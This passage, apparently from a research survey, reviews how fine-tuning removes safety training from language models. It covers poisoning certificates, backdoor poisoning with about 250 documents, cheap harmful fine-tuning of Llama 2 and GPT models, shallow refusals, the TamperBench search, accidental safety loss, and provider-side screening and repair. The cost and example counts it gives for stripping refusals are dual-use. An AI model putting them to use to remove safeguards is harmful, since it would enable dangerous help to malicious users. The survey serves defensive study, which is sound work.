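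Because an image's group depends on that image alone, adding or removing one image changes one group and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 180 of 250 classifiers classify a digit as a 7, 51 classify it as a 1, and the rest are spread across other digits. The attacker does best by using each change to turn a vote for 7 into a vote for 1, which narrows the gap of 129 by two. After 64 changes, 7 still leads by 116 to 115, so the certificate for this image is 64. In general, the certificate is half the gap in votes between the top two classes, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion.

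Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and against nine on CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small photographs. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends this general kind of certificate to models that write text. Fine-tuning only part of the model made the method faster but weakened the guarantees.

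### When there is no honest data

An attacker who fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own examples sets $\beta$ to 1, which makes each guarantee empty. Kearns and Li's limit $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ cannot exceed one half, because an error rate $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed 1, so no level of accuracy is achievable at $\beta = 1$. With $\alpha = 0$, the bounds on the list's length and on its best entry's error are both infinite. An estimator that always gives the same answer can have a breakdown point of 1, but a fine-tuning procedure like that would return the same model whatever examples it received.

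The certificate never covers more changes than half the number of classifiers, which is far too few to protect against an attacker who replaces the entire training set. The theorem still holds for a training set that the attacker wrote from scratch, but it then guarantees that adding a few more examples, even honest ones, would not undo what the attacker taught.

Barreno did consider what a defender might do against an attacker who controls all the training data. The proposal was to combine $M$ classifiers, called experts, each robust in a different way, and to keep adjusting how much the combination relies on each one as results come in. The measure of success is regret, the difference between the combination's total cost and that of the best single expert in hindsight:

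$$\text{regret}_K = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{cost}_i - \min_{m \le M} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{cost}_i^{(m)}$$

For some versions of this game, certain methods have an average regret per round that falls towards zero as the number of rounds $K$ grows, whatever the attacker does. But this guarantees only that the defender does nearly as well as the best expert, which is of little use if the attacker can defeat every expert. The guarantee also requires a defender who runs the combination of experts and wants it to succeed.

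Fine-tuning attacks differ from Kearns and Li's setting in the goal of learning as well as in the lack of honest data. Kearns and Li stress that the learner must recover the true target despite the tainted examples, not "fit the noise" by predicting those examples well. A person who fine-tunes a model to comply with harmful requests wants it to fit the examples they supply. Compliance is then the target and every example is correct, so the contamination fraction could be called 0% as easily as 100%. If the model goes on to comply with new requests of the same kind, the learner has succeeded and there is no error to bound.

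The developer can still keep the original target and count every harmful answer as an error, as tests of refusal do. This measurement is valid, but PAC theory doesn't bound the error it measures, because the theory's bounds apply when the learner's data partly reflect the target. The fine-tuning examples don't reflect the developer's target at all, so a learner that learned from them flawlessly could get every one of the developer's test questions wrong.

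### Ten examples out of how many?

It isn't obvious which data to count when measuring the attacker's share. Suppose a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and an attacker then fine-tunes it on ten examples of 500 tokens each. Those examples are 100% of the fine-tuning set, but their 5,000 tokens are only about 3 in 10 billion of all the tokens the model has been trained on. The attacker has total control if the first figure is the right measure, but the attack should be hopeless if the second is.

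The theory offers no way to choose, because it assumes that an untrained learner receives honest and false examples in a single sample and weighs them against each other. In fine-tuning, the attacker's examples come last. The loss does not include the earlier data, which affect the result only through the starting weights.

A model with a single weight $\theta$ shows how much this matters. Let the loss for an example with value $y$ be $(\theta - y)^2/2$, and let a million training examples have the value 0 and ten later ones the value 1. A fresh learner that minimises the loss over the whole mixture settles on the average, about 0.00001, and the ten examples have almost no effect. Now train on the million first, which gives $\theta = 0$, and then fine-tune on the ten. Each step moves $\theta$ a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining distance to 1, so after $t$ steps

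$$\theta_t = 1 - (1-\eta)^t$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, one pass through the ten examples brings $\theta$ to 0.65, and three passes bring it to 0.96. These values would be the same after a billion earlier examples instead of a million, because $\theta$ would still start at 0. The result depends on the size and number of the steps, which neither fraction includes.

This is the opposite of the moving detector, where old data make each further move harder. Huang and colleagues observe that even a system that retrains without its old data may carry some influence from past models. In fine-tuning that influence is large, which is why the 100% figure is misleading too. A model trained from scratch on ten examples would have only those examples to learn from, but a fine-tuned language model also draws on its pretraining, and the examples may only have to change whether it answers. A customer who uploads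 ten poems also supplies 100% of the fine-tuning set, usually without meaning any harm. The figure does not distinguish those poems from ten examples of compliance, or ten examples from ten million.

Even an outsider who slips documents into someone else's pretraining data, a setting much closer to the theory, does not always need to control a fixed share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents compromised all the models tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, to a similar degree, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Smaller experiments with poisoned fine-tuning data found the same pattern.

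This does not contradict Kearns and Li. The attacks plant backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. If the trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, the models with and without the backdoor disagree only on inputs with a tiny total probability, so $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ are both close to zero. The bound therefore allows a very small share of contaminated data to succeed, but it does not predict that the number of documents needed stays nearly constant.

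### When the provider adds its own examples

Part of the theory becomes useful again if a fine-tuning provider mixes its own examples with the customer's. The provider runs the training and contributes data that reflect its own target, so $\beta$ is below 1. The relevant share is measured among requests where the two targets differ. Suppose a customer uploads 10,000 examples, of which 100 comply with harmful requests, and the provider adds 100 refusals of similar requests. Hostile examples make up about 1% of the whole but half of the examples with harmful requests, the same split as with the newsletters.

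Unlike the owner of the spam filter, the provider knows which examples are its own, so it can tell the two worlds apart. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, in which a learner has a small set of checked examples and a large untrusted set. Picking the right answer from a list of $m$ candidates should take only a modest number of checked examples, which grows with the logarithm of $m$. But they point out that the untrusted data can reduce the need for checked data only if some of the untrusted data is honest. A customer's file may contain no examples of proper refusals, in which case the model has to learn everything about refusing from the provider's own examples.

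The theory still does not determine how much 100 refusals will offset 100 harmful answers in a model that starts from trained weights. It also assumes that the two sets are mixed. If the provider trains on its refusals first and on the customer's file afterwards, the customer's examples determine the result, as the ten did in the model with one weight.

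## Removing safety training by fine-tuning a downloaded model

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it themselves, so no provider can mix refusals into the training data. In 2023, two groups of researchers showed that such a person can undo safety training cheaply.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations, with 7 to 13 billion weights each, on 100 forbidden questions with compliant answers. Before this, the models answered between 0% and 25.5% of 200 forbidden test questions, and afterwards between 98% and 99.5%. The test questions came from three categories that the training examples did not cover (illegal activity, hate speech and malware), so the models had learned to comply in general. Meta had used about 100,000 examples in the safety training of its Llama 2 models, but fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight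 version on 50 examples raised the share of test questions it answered from 0% to 93%. After 100 examples, all in English, that model also answered 98.5% of the test questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed nearly all refusals from the largest Llama 2 model for under $200, including the cost of generating the data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned model refused five. Lermen and colleagues note that Meta had described its safety training in detail without discussing people who might fine-tune the model to remove it. *Badllama 3* (2024) put the graphics processor time needed to remove safety training at hundreds of hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

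### Which part of the answer changes first

Each token of a training answer adds $-\log p$ to the loss, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the preceding ones. Suppose a safety-trained model assigns a probability of 0.001 to the opening token of a compliant answer, but 0.8 to each later token. The opening token then adds 6.9 to the loss, and each later token adds 0.22.

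The model computes a raw score for every token and turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient pushes up the target token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is that token's current probability. This factor is 0.999 for the opening token and 0.2 for each later one. Every example also pushes the opening away from refusal, whereas the pushes on later tokens vary with the subject of the answer. Raising the opening token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 makes the whole answer 500 times as likely, even if the later tokens' probabilities stay the same.

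In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples. The loss, the gradient and the change in the model's predictions were all largest at the first few tokens. The share of harmful test requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

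The same arithmetic helps explain why general ability mostly survives. If the training answers are fluent prose of the kind the model would write anyway, most of their tokens already have low loss, and a few updates do not move the weights far. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model's average score on six ability tests fell from 55.8 to 55.1. The score of Lermen and colleagues' model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 62% to 63%.

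But multiple-choice tests can miss some of the damage. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) had another language model grade written answers to harmless trivia questions. Llama 3 models they had fine-tuned to remove refusals typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, although their multiple-choice accuracy had barely changed.

### Shallow refusals, forgetting and hidden knowledge

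Qi and colleagues argue that a hundred examples can undo safety training that used a hundred thousand because that training changes little beyond the opening of an answer. The Llama 2 chat model they tested began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took the base version of the model, without safety training, and forced its replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%, because in ordinary text people who apologise and refuse seldom go on to help.

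A developer can make a model look safe by changing only the first few words of its answers, and the usual training puts little pressure on the rest. People who write example refusals do not start them with half a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores only the answers the model itself produces, so it has little to penalise once nearly all of them open with a refusal.

If the shortcut explains the fragility, keeping the opening tokens stable during fine-tuning should preserve the refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this with a modified loss that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. It still learned harmless tasks almost as well. An attacker with the weights has no reason to use this loss, but the experiment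 is good evidence that much of the effect of harmful fine-tuning depends on the opening tokens.

Shallowness is only part of the explanation. Qi and colleagues also trained a model to return to refusing after it had begun a harmful answer. Attacks that forced the first five tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the deeper refusals, though less completely in several cases.

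Another explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill because training on a new one changes the weights that the old one needed. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats refusal as the old skill and adapts six existing methods for preventing forgetting, such as replaying stored safety examples or limiting changes to the weights most important for refusing. These methods consistently preserved refusals better than ordinary fine-tuning, whether the data was harmless or contained some harmful examples. But the success of replay does not establish that fine-tuning had erased the skill, because replayed examples would also help a model that still had the skill and had stopped using it.

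Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found a way to distinguish these possibilities. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 more people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates. After they briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people, its accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. The retraining contained nothing about that other half, so the model must have kept the facts and lost only the tendency to give them when asked.

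Refusals recovered similarly. After fine-tuning on ten examples, a Llama 2 chat model went from refusing every harmful test request to refusing none, and training on ten refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies, because refusing is easy to learn. Ten refusals might work as well on a model that had never had safety training.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied a model that had stopped refusing after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. They decoded the activations after each layer as if the model ended there, and compared the scores of typical refusal and compliance words. The refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, much as before fine-tuning, but the compliance score now rose earlier and ended higher. The model apparently still computed much of what it needed for a refusal,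 but the late layers favoured an answer.

Some of their other evidence is less convincing. Forcing replies to begin with an apology reduced one fine-tuned model's harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9%, which they take as a sign that the safety training had survived. But Qi and colleagues had found that a forced apology reduces harmful answers from base models too. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, but this was almost bound to happen because those activations almost completely determine the next token.

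Guo and colleagues' main claim is about sharpness, a measure of how strongly a small change in the weights can affect the probability of a given answer. After the fine-tuning, sharpness in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and about 1.2-fold for science answers in a parallel test. Part of the rise for refusals may be an effect of the model refusing less often rather than a cause, because the gradient for an answer tends to grow as the answer becomes less likely.

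These experiments tested whether fine-tuning can remove refusals. The clearest evidence on whether it can also teach a model dangerous knowledge comes from models that never acquired that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents about biology that could help with weapons. These models substantially resisted fine-tuning on such material for up to 10,000 updates and 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred updates, and often within a few dozen. A dataset of a hundred 500-token examples contains 50,000 tokens, one six-thousandth of the 300 million used here. A dataset that small can unlock knowledge a model already has, but it can't teach a large body of missing knowledge. The filtered models could still use dangerous information included in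 the prompt.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other causes that researchers have suggested, including that safety depends on a small share of the weights and that models are "elastic", quickly returning to behavior learned from the much larger pretraining data. Most of these ideas are compatible. A short fine-tuning run seems mainly to override a refusal concentrated at the start of the answer, without erasing the knowledge behind it. Forgetting matters more in longer runs. When Guo and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmless examples, the model's general ability fell sharply along with its refusals, but 50 safety examples were still enough to restore the refusals.

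### Searching for the worst case

A model that withstands one fine-tuning attack may still fail against a better one. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried six fine-tuning methods on four models. Thirteen examples were enough to make three of the models much less safe. The fourth, Google's Gemma 2, resisted five of the methods but not the sixth, so a test with any of those five alone would have made it look secure.

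TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, addresses this with a systematic search. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights against nine methods of tampering:

- Two methods train directly on harmful examples, one by changing all the weights and the other through LoRA.
- One trains on harmful material in several languages.
- Three combine harmful training examples with tricks of the kind that people use in chat to get round refusals.
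- Two train on harmless data, to imitate accidents.
- One leaves the weights alone and disturbs the activations while the model runs.

An automated search tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and method, or 360 per model across the nine methods. For each pair, the researchers kept the most harmful result among those where the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than 10%.

Every model reached a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74 on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1. A model that never refused, and whose answers all earned 4 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness, would score 0.75. The six methods that trained on harmful examples averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models, so success did not depend on one particular method. Disturbing the activations had a comparatively mild effect on the models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

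The settings the search varies are part of $H$, which only the defender could choose in the Berkeley group's game. Someone with a private copy can also repeat the search as often as they like without the developer noticing, so the worst case is a more useful measure here than a typical attempt.

The figure of 21 includes base models, which have little or no safety training to remove. For these models, a high score after fine-tuning may mainly mean that the model has learned to answer questions properly. After fine-tuning, the chat version of Qwen3-4B was less harmful than its base model, averaging 0.76 against 0.84 across the malicious attacks. Chat versions of Llama 3, however, were typically more harmful than their base models, apparently because they wrote better answers.

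Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks on their safeguards. Most did no better than the undefended model. The TAR defence lowered the worst case by 0.12, but even before any attack, the model trained with it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with roughly 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving ability. Two of these defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, about what guessing among ten options would give, and the malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70.

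The defences did better against a weakened attack, which allowed only a short training run with 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned one defence against this attack, the attack left Qwen3-8B with a harmfulness score of 0.07 instead of 0.56. The gains on the other models were smaller. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every tuned defence they tried. The weakened attack is close to what the spam filter experiments assumed, so the defences helped most under conditions like those of the original causative attacks. They failed when the attacker controlled all the data and the length of the training.

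Most of this evidence comes from small models. In preliminary tests of LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, versus 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, versus 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. These results give no sign that size protects a model, but they cover only two larger models and few methods. TamperBench also tested only safeguards that rely on refusal, and left out models that lack the dangerous knowledge, like those of O'Brien and colleagues.

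### How the effect grows with model size

Dombrowski and colleagues followed the Llama 3 family from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They wanted to know how much dangerous help a model could give with and without its refusals. No public test measures this directly, since its answer key would itself be dangerous, so they multiplied two other measurements. One is compliance $c$, the share of dangerous requests about biology that the model answers. The other is accuracy $a$ on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover related knowledge. The safety gap is the difference that removing the safeguards makes:

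$$\text{safety gap} = c_{\text{removed}}\,a_{\text{removed}} - c_{\text{original}}\,a_{\text{original}}$$

Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but accuracy rose with model size, from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% for both of these models, compliance multiplied by accuracy increases by $0.9 \times 0.55 \approx 0.50$ for the smallest and $0.9 \times 0.85 \approx 0.77$ for the largest. This gap can grow with size just because larger models are more accurate, even if their refusals are no easier to remove.

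With the safeguards in place, the product stayed below 0.05 for most sizes. A developer who tests only the finished chat model would therefore see almost no increase in danger from the smallest model to the largest. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied with more of the requests from the start.

The product is a rough measure. Each WMDP-Bio question has four options, so a model that answered at random but complied 95% of the time would still score about 0.24. The product also doesn't account for the drop in the quality of written answers after fine-tuning, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it may overestimate danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless substitutes. They found the same growth with size in the Qwen 2.5 family, but tested no other families.

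### Losing safety by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when every example is harmless and nobody wants that result, as *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) warned early on. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instructions and answers from a public dataset. The table gives the share of harmful test requests that received an unsafe answer, along with the MMLU score:

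| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe answers | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B, unsafe answers | Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

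The training method mattered as much as the data. With LoRA, 100 examples did no measurable harm to safety. Training all the weights severely reduced safety, and in the Llama model it also damaged general ability, which fell close to the 25% expected from guessing after 5,000 examples. The Qwen result for 100 examples is better evidence of a specific weakness in refusals, because MMLU fell by less than five points while unsafe answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

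Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few unusual examples caused the unsafe answers. They used two methods to pick the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with the safety training. Even when fine-tuned on these examples, the Llama model and two versions with extra safety training gave unsafe answers more than half the time.

Other researchers have seen smaller effects. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on harmless tasks, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on summaries but only to 3.3% after mathematics. An early Gemma model hardly changed after either. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the loss of safety from ordinary harmless data as "comparatively modest" in their tests. Differences in training may account for much of the disagreement, since the results for LoRA and for changing all the weights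 were so far apart. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the effect in audio models too, where fine-tuning on harmless but specially selected recordings raised compliance with harmful requests from under 10% to as much as 87%.

Wang and colleagues explain the variation by how much the examples change the model's behavior and in what way. Training a model to answer harmless requests it would otherwise have refused reduces its tendency to refuse. This change may spread to harmful requests, but only if it is large and the model cannot fit the examples by learning a narrow rule about them. They compared two harmless datasets on which the original model refused 91% and 94% of the requests. The model complied with 69% of harmful test requests after training on the first dataset, which allowed no such rule, and with 5% after training on the second, which did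 allow one. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the difference is very large.

Accidental removal of safety training has no obvious place in an attack taxonomy. The Berkeley group's game assumes an attacker who wants the learner to make errors, but a company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer service records has no such aim. Hossain and colleagues include such cases in TamperBench as accidental tampering, which they distinguish from malicious tampering by intent.

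The old taxonomy can describe what may happen next. Dombrowski and colleagues imagine a well-meaning developer who fine-tunes a model and then publishes it or offers it as a service. If a stranger asks this model a dangerous question and gets an answer, the question is at most an exploratory attack, because the stranger had no influence on the training. If the same stranger had deliberately supplied the harmless training examples to weaken the model, that would have been a causative attack, even if the examples and the resulting weights were identical. It would have been much like the dictionary attack, which used correctly labelled spam.

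Learning theory handles accidents more easily than a classification of attackers by their powers does, because it studies random errors alongside malicious ones, and a guarantee against the worst errors also covers random ones. Similarly, a model that kept its refusals through every deliberate attempt to remove them would also keep them when fine-tuned by someone with no intent to remove them, but surviving a few harmless datasets is little evidence that it would withstand an attacker. A model whose refusals can be removed by fine-tuning has that weakness whether or not anyone exploits it. The classification can describe how an attacker might use the weakness, but it has no category for a developer who weakens a model by mistake.

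## Fine-tuning through a provider's service

The provider of a fine-tuning service keeps the weights and does the training, so it can inspect the data, alter the training, test the resulting model and refuse to run it.

### From upload to use

OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells access to many of OpenAI's models, describe much the same sequence in their guides for customers:

| Step | What the customer controls | What the provider controls |
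|---|---|---|
| Upload | Writes every example | Receives a copy |
| Screening | Can correct a rejected file and resubmit it | Sets the rules and rejects files |
| Training | Picks a base model, a method and a few settings | Writes the algorithm and runs it |
| Testing | Learns which categories of harm the model failed | Chooses the tests and the pass marks |
| Serving | Sends requests and decides who else may | Holds the weights, runs the model and can withdraw it |
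| Logs | Keeps its own records | Can record files, jobs and requests |

OpenAI requires at least ten training examples, and a fine-tuning job may take minutes or hours. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists the number of passes through the data and the learning rate among the settings customers can change. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* says that Microsoft scans the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training, then simulates conversations with the new model and checks them for the same categories. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and the evaluation stores only its verdict.

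In the notation of the Berkeley group's game, the provider computes

$$f = H_\lambda\bigl(\theta_0,\ \text{screen}(D) \cup D_{\text{safe}}\bigr)$$

and serves $f$ only if it passes the tests. Here $D$ is the customer's file, $D_{\text{safe}}$ is any set of refusals the provider adds, $\theta_0$ is the starting weights and $\lambda$ is the settings. The customer chooses $D$ and, within limits, $\lambda$. The provider chooses everything else.

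Most of the trusted-learner assumption therefore still holds. Unlike the owner of a spam filter, the provider also knows who supplied each example and can examine the finished model before anyone uses it. But the customer may have written all the new data, and the provider deploys the resulting model for that same customer.

### The experiments of 2023

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, published in October 2023, established this line of research. One of its lead authors, Xiangyu Qi, later led the study of opening tokens. The paper covers people with downloaded weights and customers of a service together, but assumes that both use the vendor's default training algorithm. Its attacker can design the data and little else, and so resembles a causative attacker who controls an unusually large share of the data.

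They tested Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model, which they trained themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through the company's service. For the test they wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of replies that received a 5:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B chat |
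|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 31.8%, up from 5.5% | 16.1%, up from 0.3% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 23.9%, up from 4.5% | 12.1%, up from 0.6% |

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The starting rates for both differ from those in the first row because the researchers used each dataset with its own system prompt.

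Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and, to the researchers' knowledge, triggered none of OpenAI's safety measures. The training and test requests did not overlap, so the model had learned to comply with harmful requests in general. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the model's safety less, but did so without anyone intending it. Safety declined more in some categories than in others, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones. The researchers suggest that the original safety training may have covered these categories less well.

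A month later, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, reported a similar result for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. After training on 340 examples, it gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 test requests, up from 6.8%. Its score on MMLU fell only from 82.0% to 81.3%. They estimated the total cost at under $245, most of it for writing and checking the data. The test requests came from the same sources as the training requests, which probably raised the success rate. When asked directly, the fine-tuned model answered 10 of 16 harder requests.

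Both teams told OpenAI before publishing, and both results describe a service that has since changed. Zhan and colleagues found that, after their disclosure, OpenAI had begun to filter some harmful training prompts. By December 2023, according to *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), the filter was blocking openly harmful files for GPT-4, though not for GPT-3.5. OpenAI later added a test of the fine-tuned model. It now describes a test that covers 13 categories of harm, each with its own pass mark. If too many answers in any category fail, the customer cannot deploy the model.

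### Screening the data

In 2023, the usual moderation tools were poor at screening fine-tuning data. When Qi's team ran the 100 openly harmful examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool, it flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, asked to judge the examples against the usage policy, gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score, so a better judge could catch the obvious cases without a new method. But screening examples one at a time has known limits, because a dataset can change a model in ways that no single example reveals.

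A newer approach estimates what each example would do to the model. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, start with a safety score $s(\theta)$, which measures how much more strongly the model favours opening its reply to a harmful request with a refusal than with agreement. For plain gradient descent, the harmfulness of a training example $x$ is

$$h(x) = \nabla L(\theta_0, x) \cdot \nabla s(\theta_0)$$

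where $L$ is the training loss. One step on $x$ moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla L$, so to a first approximation it changes the safety score by $-\eta\, h(x)$. Take a model with two weights, for which the gradient of the safety score is $(1, 2)$. An example whose loss gradient is $(3, 1)$ has $h = 5$, and a step with $\eta = 0.01$ lowers the safety score by about 0.05. An example with the gradient $(2, -1)$ has $h = 0$ and leaves the score roughly where it was, whatever its text looks like.

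In the design by Hu and colleagues, the provider first trains on the whole file and tests the model for safety. The provider scores the examples only if the model fails, then removes the worst and trains again from the original weights. In experiments that mixed harmless tasks with harmful examples in various proportions, the attack success rate stayed below 6% and the models still learned their tasks. Scoring takes about as much compute as one extra pass through the data. An honest customer whose model fails loses some examples and waits for a second run. Hu and colleagues assume that the provider's safety test is accurate, so the method misses any harmful behavior that the test misses.

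Screening also requires the provider to read data that may be confidential, and it sometimes rejects files for no evident reason. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that the service refused a file for GPT-4.1 mini as unsafe. The customer says that the same file had worked with GPT-3.5 and that OpenAI's moderation model had flagged nothing in it, even at a very strict setting. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the customer was right about the data, but a customer in that position has little information for working out why the file was refused. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails its content checks.

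### Adding refusals, limiting the change and repairing the model

The limits from learning theory did not settle how far 100 refusals would offset 100 harmful answers in a model that starts from trained weights, but Qi's team measured this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding ten refusals to the 100 harmful examples reduced the rate of the most harmful replies from 91.8% to 72.1%. Adding 50 reduced it to 26.4% and adding 100 to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. With the harmless Alpaca data, adding 250 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 lowered it no further.

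More recent methods do better, at varying cost. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned the 7B Llama 2 chat model to write database queries in the language SQL, then compared ways of protecting its refusals. The data were harmless, so the comparison shows how well each method prevents accidents and what it costs an honest customer:

| Method | Harmful requests answered | SQL score | MMLU | Extra processor time |
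|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.0% | 14.9 | 45.8 | n/a |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.8 | n/a |
| Mix in safety data (Lisa) | 12.0% | 94.3 | 44.6 | 12 min |
| Mix in refusals tied to a secret phrase (BackdoorAlign) | 6.9% | 91.5 | 43.2 | 13 min |
| Hold the opening tokens steady (ConstrainedSFT) | 3.3% | 98.5 | 45.3 | 15 min |
| Adjust the training token by token (STAR-DSS) | 0.0% | 99.0 | 45.7 | 147 min |
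| Afterwards, remove weights linked to harm (Antidote) | 10.8% | 92.5 | 44.1 | 2 min |
| Afterwards, reset part of the change (DirectionAlign) | 2.1% | 96.8 | 44.9 | 80 min |
| Afterwards, train on one refusal | 0.0% | 99.4 | 45.8 | 1 min |

The two methods that mix in data lowered performance on the customer's task by five to eight points. Constraining the training lowered performance less, and STAR-DSS also prevented every harmful answer, but it needed almost two and a half hours of extra processor time. Microsoft already constrains its customers' training more simply, with LoRA, which can prevent some accidents but does not stop a deliberate attack.

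The last row shows the method that Zhang and colleagues propose. They chose the single refusal by an automated search through 256 candidates. They also tested the method after deliberate attacks with 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful requests answered fell from 95.5% to zero for Llama 3.1 8B, from 98.8% to 10.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 98.5% to 16.4% for Mistral 7B. Qwen and Mistral had answered 12.1% and 23.6% before any fine-tuning, so after the repair they answered slightly fewer harmful requests than they had originally. On GPT-4.1, the repair used ten examples, the service's minimum, and removed the 12.4% of harmful answers that SQL training had caused.

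Zheng and colleagues found that ten refusals restored a Llama 2 model's safety, so the large effect of a single refusal is less surprising. Zhang and colleagues propose that the gradients for safety lie in a small number of directions, nearly opposite to those of harmful training, so one well-chosen example can push back along most of them. A repaired model might still refuse harmless requests more often, which scores for SQL and general knowledge would not necessarily reveal. And because Microsoft lets customers fine-tune an OpenAI model that has already been fine-tuned, the provider would have to repeat the repair after every job.

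The survey by Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of the process rarely work against attacks at another. A provider controls all the stages, so it can combine defences, but each one it adds has its own drawbacks.

### Testing before serving

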